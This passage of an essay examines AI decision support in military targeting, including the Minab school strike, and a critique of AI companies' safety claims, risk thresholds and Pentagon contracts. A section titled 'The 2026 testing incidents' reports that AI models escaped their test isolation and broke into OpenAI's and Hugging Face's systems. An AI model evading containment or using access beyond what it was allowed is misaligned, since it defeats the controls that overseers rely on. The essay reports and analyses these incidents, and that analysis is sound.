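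On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show the change. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that had not been adequately supervised by humans. But officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime", not new technology.

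In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), though its headline names only AI as a cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

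Petraeus may well be right, but that does little to clear the system of blame. Khlaaf objects to decision support because people approve what a machine suggests without checking it, and Bloomberg's sources described something similar. Nothing published shows that Claude had a part in this strike. The Intercept reported that Dario Amodei, when asked, said he did not know whether Anthropic's tools were used in it.

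The military itself may not always know whether AI was used in a particular strike. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A Central Command official had said that AI helped identify the targets that night. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication AI had been used, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described.

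### Speed and accuracy

Supporters of these systems point first to their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI lets officers sift huge amounts of data in seconds and decide "faster than the enemy can react". Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said 20 people using Maven had outperformed the team of 2,000 that picked targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US military also says officers review every target. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its tools produce more targets "not at the expense of accuracy" and had often helped it reduce civilian casualties.

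It could be true, since human analysts get tired, overlook things and also rely on old maps. A system that compared each target with last week's satellite images might have shown that the base in Minab had become a school. Time saved in searching could also go into checking targets, but in Iran much of it seems to have gone into hitting more of them. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many teams work in parallel and planners had presumably prepared part of the list beforehand. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says that armies have used AI in targeting for years, but that the scale and pace in Iran seem new. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

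Published test results could settle some of this, but there seem to be none for language models used in targeting. The closest figure is for Maven's image recognition, whose accuracy Airwars says can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather abruptly changes the landscape.

Even with a much higher accuracy rate, most alerts can be wrong. Suppose software monitors 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 belong to the enemy and the rest are civilian, and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag 95 enemy vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so more than four in five of its alerts will be wrong. Whether those errors lead to deaths depends on how officers act on the alerts.

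A 2019 strike in Syria shows that correctly detecting a vehicle is not enough to justify attacking it. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm laborers home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

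The same article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), looks for an effect across a whole campaign. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). But shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. That change could account for the whole increase. The figures therefore do not show that Maven made strikes deadlier, and they do not support the claim that it made them safer.

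### General ability

*Mind the Gap* claims that deep neural networks, on which foundation models are built, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". If true, this would settle much of the question, but it now looks wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had no earlier proof to copy. The claim could still hold if all of mathematics counted as part of the training data, but training data also contains a great deal about war, so the claim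 would then rule out very little.

Still, a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may be bad at identifying targets. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time and one success is enough. No program can check whether a building is still a barracks. A wrong answer may look like a right one until the missile lands, and a model that relies on an outdated map will choose the wrong building however well it reasons. A commander needs to know how often the system's recommendations are wrong, with the data it will actually have and an enemy trying to fool it. The Pentagon could estimate this by comparing past recommendations with what investigators later found. It would need a record of which strikes began with a recommendation, and Central Command could not say whether the one in al-Rawi's case did.

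## What do the deals show about the companies' safety claims?

Even if the Pentagon measured how often a model's recommendations are wrong, someone would still have to decide what error rate is low enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the public should make this decision, but AI companies have taken it over. They think this does the most damage in military work, where the companies then judge how many deaths from a model's mistakes are acceptable.

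### Who sets the risk threshold

Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr used "risk tolerance" to mean the amount of risk a society will put up with. A risk threshold is a level, based on that tolerance, above which someone has to act. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the everyday risks people already accept, and a far stricter target for designers.

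Engineers can estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but Starr thought that in a democracy their job ends there. Elected representatives and regulators then weigh the estimate against what the public values, and the public cares about more than the total harm. Many people would think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, though the number of lost days is the same. Starr thought that autocracies and military organizations neglect this concern for the individual. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that AI companies that set their own thresholds are copying the autocracies they promise to help America beat.

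The history is more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Until 1974, one US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its successor published safety goals for power plants in 1983, about 25 years after the first full-scale American plant opened. Military practice is even less democratic, since under the Pentagon's own system safety standard, its officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Khlaaf and Myers West may be right to ask for more public say over military AI than the public has had over most weapons, but that goes beyond defending the old rules.

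### Safety revisionism

They use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety terms and methods with looser ones. Safety engineers judge the harm a system could do in a particular use, but AI companies often call a model "safe" if it is aligned, meaning it does what its makers intend, or if it lacks certain dangerous abilities. A perfectly aligned model could still propose a school as a target because its map was out of date.

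Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about general benchmarks, arguing that a model's high score on a set of puzzles gives a commander little evidence that it can find targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against the requirements for that type, and have no test for vehicles in general.

Khlaaf and Myers West object most to how the companies have used the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Traditionally, the safety threshold is set first. The developer then claims that the system meets it, supports that claim with hazard analyses and tests, and answers attempts to refute it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead described a robustness target "based on a safety case", which makes the standard depend on the argument that is supposed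 to show it has been met. Anthropic's policy called for a case that its models would not "strategically undermine our safety measures" or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Anthropic neither defined those terms nor specified how unlikely such events must be.

The companies still tend not to estimate how often a model will cause harm in a given job. Anthropic described the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", in a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. OpenAI does set thresholds for capability. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model was the first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools,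 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to cause harm in a particular use.

A company can also loosen rules it wrote itself, whereas an aircraft maker could not relax its certification requirements just because a competitor had. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revised safety policy commits it to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it much less constrained than before. Khlaaf called the change an announcement that Anthropic was "open for business", in comments republished by the AI Now Institute.

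### A worked example

Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate what they want with Safety Integrity Levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when needed. Suppose the function is a check, by software and people together, that should block attacks on civilian sites. The check is needed each time a civilian site appears on a list of proposed targets, and it fails if it lets the site through. US forces hit roughly 13,000 targets in Iran. If 1% of 13,000 proposed targets were civilian sites, the check would have to catch all 130.

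| Level | Chance of failure per use | Failures in 10,000 uses | Expected failures in 130 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 | 1.3 to 13 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 | 0.13 to 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 | 0.013 to 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 | 0.0013 to 0.013 |

In a campaign of this size, planners should expect to attack between one and 13 civilian sites at level 1. At level 4, they should expect to attack at most one civilian site in about 77 such campaigns.

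Human review can help the model reach the level. If the model misses 5% of civilian sites and an officer catches 99% of those errors, only 0.05% get through, which is level 3. If the officer trusts the software and catches only half, 2.5% get through, which is level 1. The value of human approval therefore depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much.

Neither the Pentagon nor any AI company seems to have published a figure like this for a language model used in targeting. Khlaaf and Myers West do not say which level targeting should meet, and a high level would be very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a check fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure, compared with 29 for less than once in ten. Engineers can often support a strict claim about a simple design by analyzing it as well as testing it, but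 nobody can yet analyze a large language model that thoroughly. Requiring level 4 might therefore effectively ban language models from targeting.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is hard to accept in war, where a commander who turns down the software still has to choose targets using people who make mistakes too. If people alone would wrongly approve 5% of civilian sites as targets and people with the software 2%, rejecting the software would lead to more civilian deaths, even though both rates are level 1. A flaw in a model does affect every team that uses it, whereas an analyst's blind spot affects only that analyst's work. That is a good reason to test for repeated errors, but the human error rate still belongs in the comparison.

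### What the contract documents revealed

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents it had sued to obtain about the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have a "clear vision" of what they will build next, which could help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

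Khlaaf told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and had favored risks that suit the labs, such as an arms race. She called the arrangement a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", and said independent assessments would serve the public better.

Suppliers normally analyze their own products' risks because they know the systems best. The developer usually writes the safety case, and someone independent then looks for flaws in it. Khlaaf's hazard analysis of Codex, for example, was largely OpenAI's work. The clause is a problem if nobody independent checks the forecasts, and the documents do not show whether anyone does. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The Google and xAI documents had no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network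 agreements.

Another part of the contracts supports Khlaaf's objection better. The companies also agreed to inform the Pentagon's AI strategy and give feedback so that AI could be "delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". The firms selling the models therefore advise the buyer on how widely to use them, which goes well beyond the role Starr allowed technologists.

Two of the documents indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts handed over by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. The documents are weak evidence about the deal OpenAI signed.

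In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says OpenAI also supports evaluations by public institutions before deployment. These steps partly answer the charge of self-reporting, but they would answer it better if the assessors' announced task included military uses.

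### Hypocrisy and inadequate testing

Khlaaf accuses AI companies of hypocrisy for advertising caution while selling to armies. She also says their tests cannot show that a model is safe for military work.

The deals are weak evidence of hypocrisy. A company can believe both that AI is dangerous and that democracies should have the best AI, and Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep two of its stated limits. Its conduct with Mythos, which it withheld from the public as too powerful, is harder to defend. Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break* cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were inside the National Security Agency, using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had promised not to waive its ban on malicious hacking. It might reply that the ban does not cover an authorized state operation,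 but customers who read the ban could fairly feel misled.

Khlaaf's criticism of the companies' testing does not depend on their motives, because a company with no evidence about targeting leaves a commander poorly informed even if it is sincere about safety. Signing a contract does not prove that the tests were bad, though. The companies' best reply is that a general model needs general capability tests. Khlaaf's analysis of Codex began with such tests, and she and Myers West accept that they can help. But once a contract names a use such as drone defense or intelligence analysis, the company and the Pentagon can test the model for that use.

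OpenAI can also reply that it has adopted safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced them, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Khlaaf's discipline has had some influence here, but these safety cases are about training and releasing models. A sound argument that a model will stay inside its test environment doesn't show how often it will mistranslate an intercepted phone call.

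OpenAI has also proposed that all developers prove their safeguards before passing agreed capability limits, but it left the exact threshold open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Starr would have wanted someone other than the developers to set the threshold.

Khlaaf and Myers West are least fair when they write that "AI safety" proponents use fears of extinction to speed up military adoption. Some people who fear extinction do support faster military adoption, but many others want to stop the AI race. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading labs. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Even Anthropic wrote in June that the world should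 have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Similar incidents followed at Anthropic and Meta, according to OODA Loop's *The AI cybersecurity arms race is on*.

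Khlaaf cited the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as a reason to doubt that the companies are fit to help build the military's guardrails. Her doubt about containment is reasonable, since a company that could not isolate a model in its own laboratory should have to prove that it can do so elsewhere.

In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West criticized the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to foundation models. They cited the fear that a model might undermine its maker's safety measures as an example of an unverifiable claim. The incidents about fifteen months later also count against that criticism, because models defeated safety measures that nobody had told them to attack.

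Boyan Milanov, Khlaaf's colleague, faults the companies for not using standard cybersecurity protocols, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, blames "a chain of poor human decisions" and rejects the image of a rogue AI escaping. Both may be right, but a hazard analysis would list the weak controls and the model's ability to defeat them as joint causes, whether or not the model "wanted" to get out.

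None of this makes human extinction likely. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given a figure of 10% to 20%, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", which supports Khlaaf's complaint that these figures do not come from risk analysis. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, Khlaaf was still separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in November 2026. That distinction is sound as long as the real concerns now include models defeating their controls.

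### Mythos

Khlaaf had doubted another claim about dangerous abilities in April 2026, when Anthropic said its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws and restricted access to the model. She noted that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real. In comments collected by the AI Now Institute, she called the announcement "a marketing post" and argued that restricting the model also kept outside experts from checking the claims.

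She asked the right questions. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. When Mythos examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it reported five vulnerabilities. The maintainers concluded that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". But five reports on one carefully maintained program are a tiny sample.

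Later results make "marketing" look too dismissive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos could complete multi-step simulated network intrusions without human help. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July Mythos, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. Its designers withdrew it the next day, which is strong evidence that the finding was not a false positive.

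Khlaaf's objection about access has held up better. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* noted that most independent evaluators could not test the later Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. The UK institute did test it, but some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal methods, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Simula added that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about some parts of its testing.

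*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) takes Mythos's abilities seriously and argues that a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws should not be governed "solely by the internal judgment of its creators". This argument gets stronger as the models improve, so Khlaaf could concede what Mythos can do and still make her case for independent assessment.
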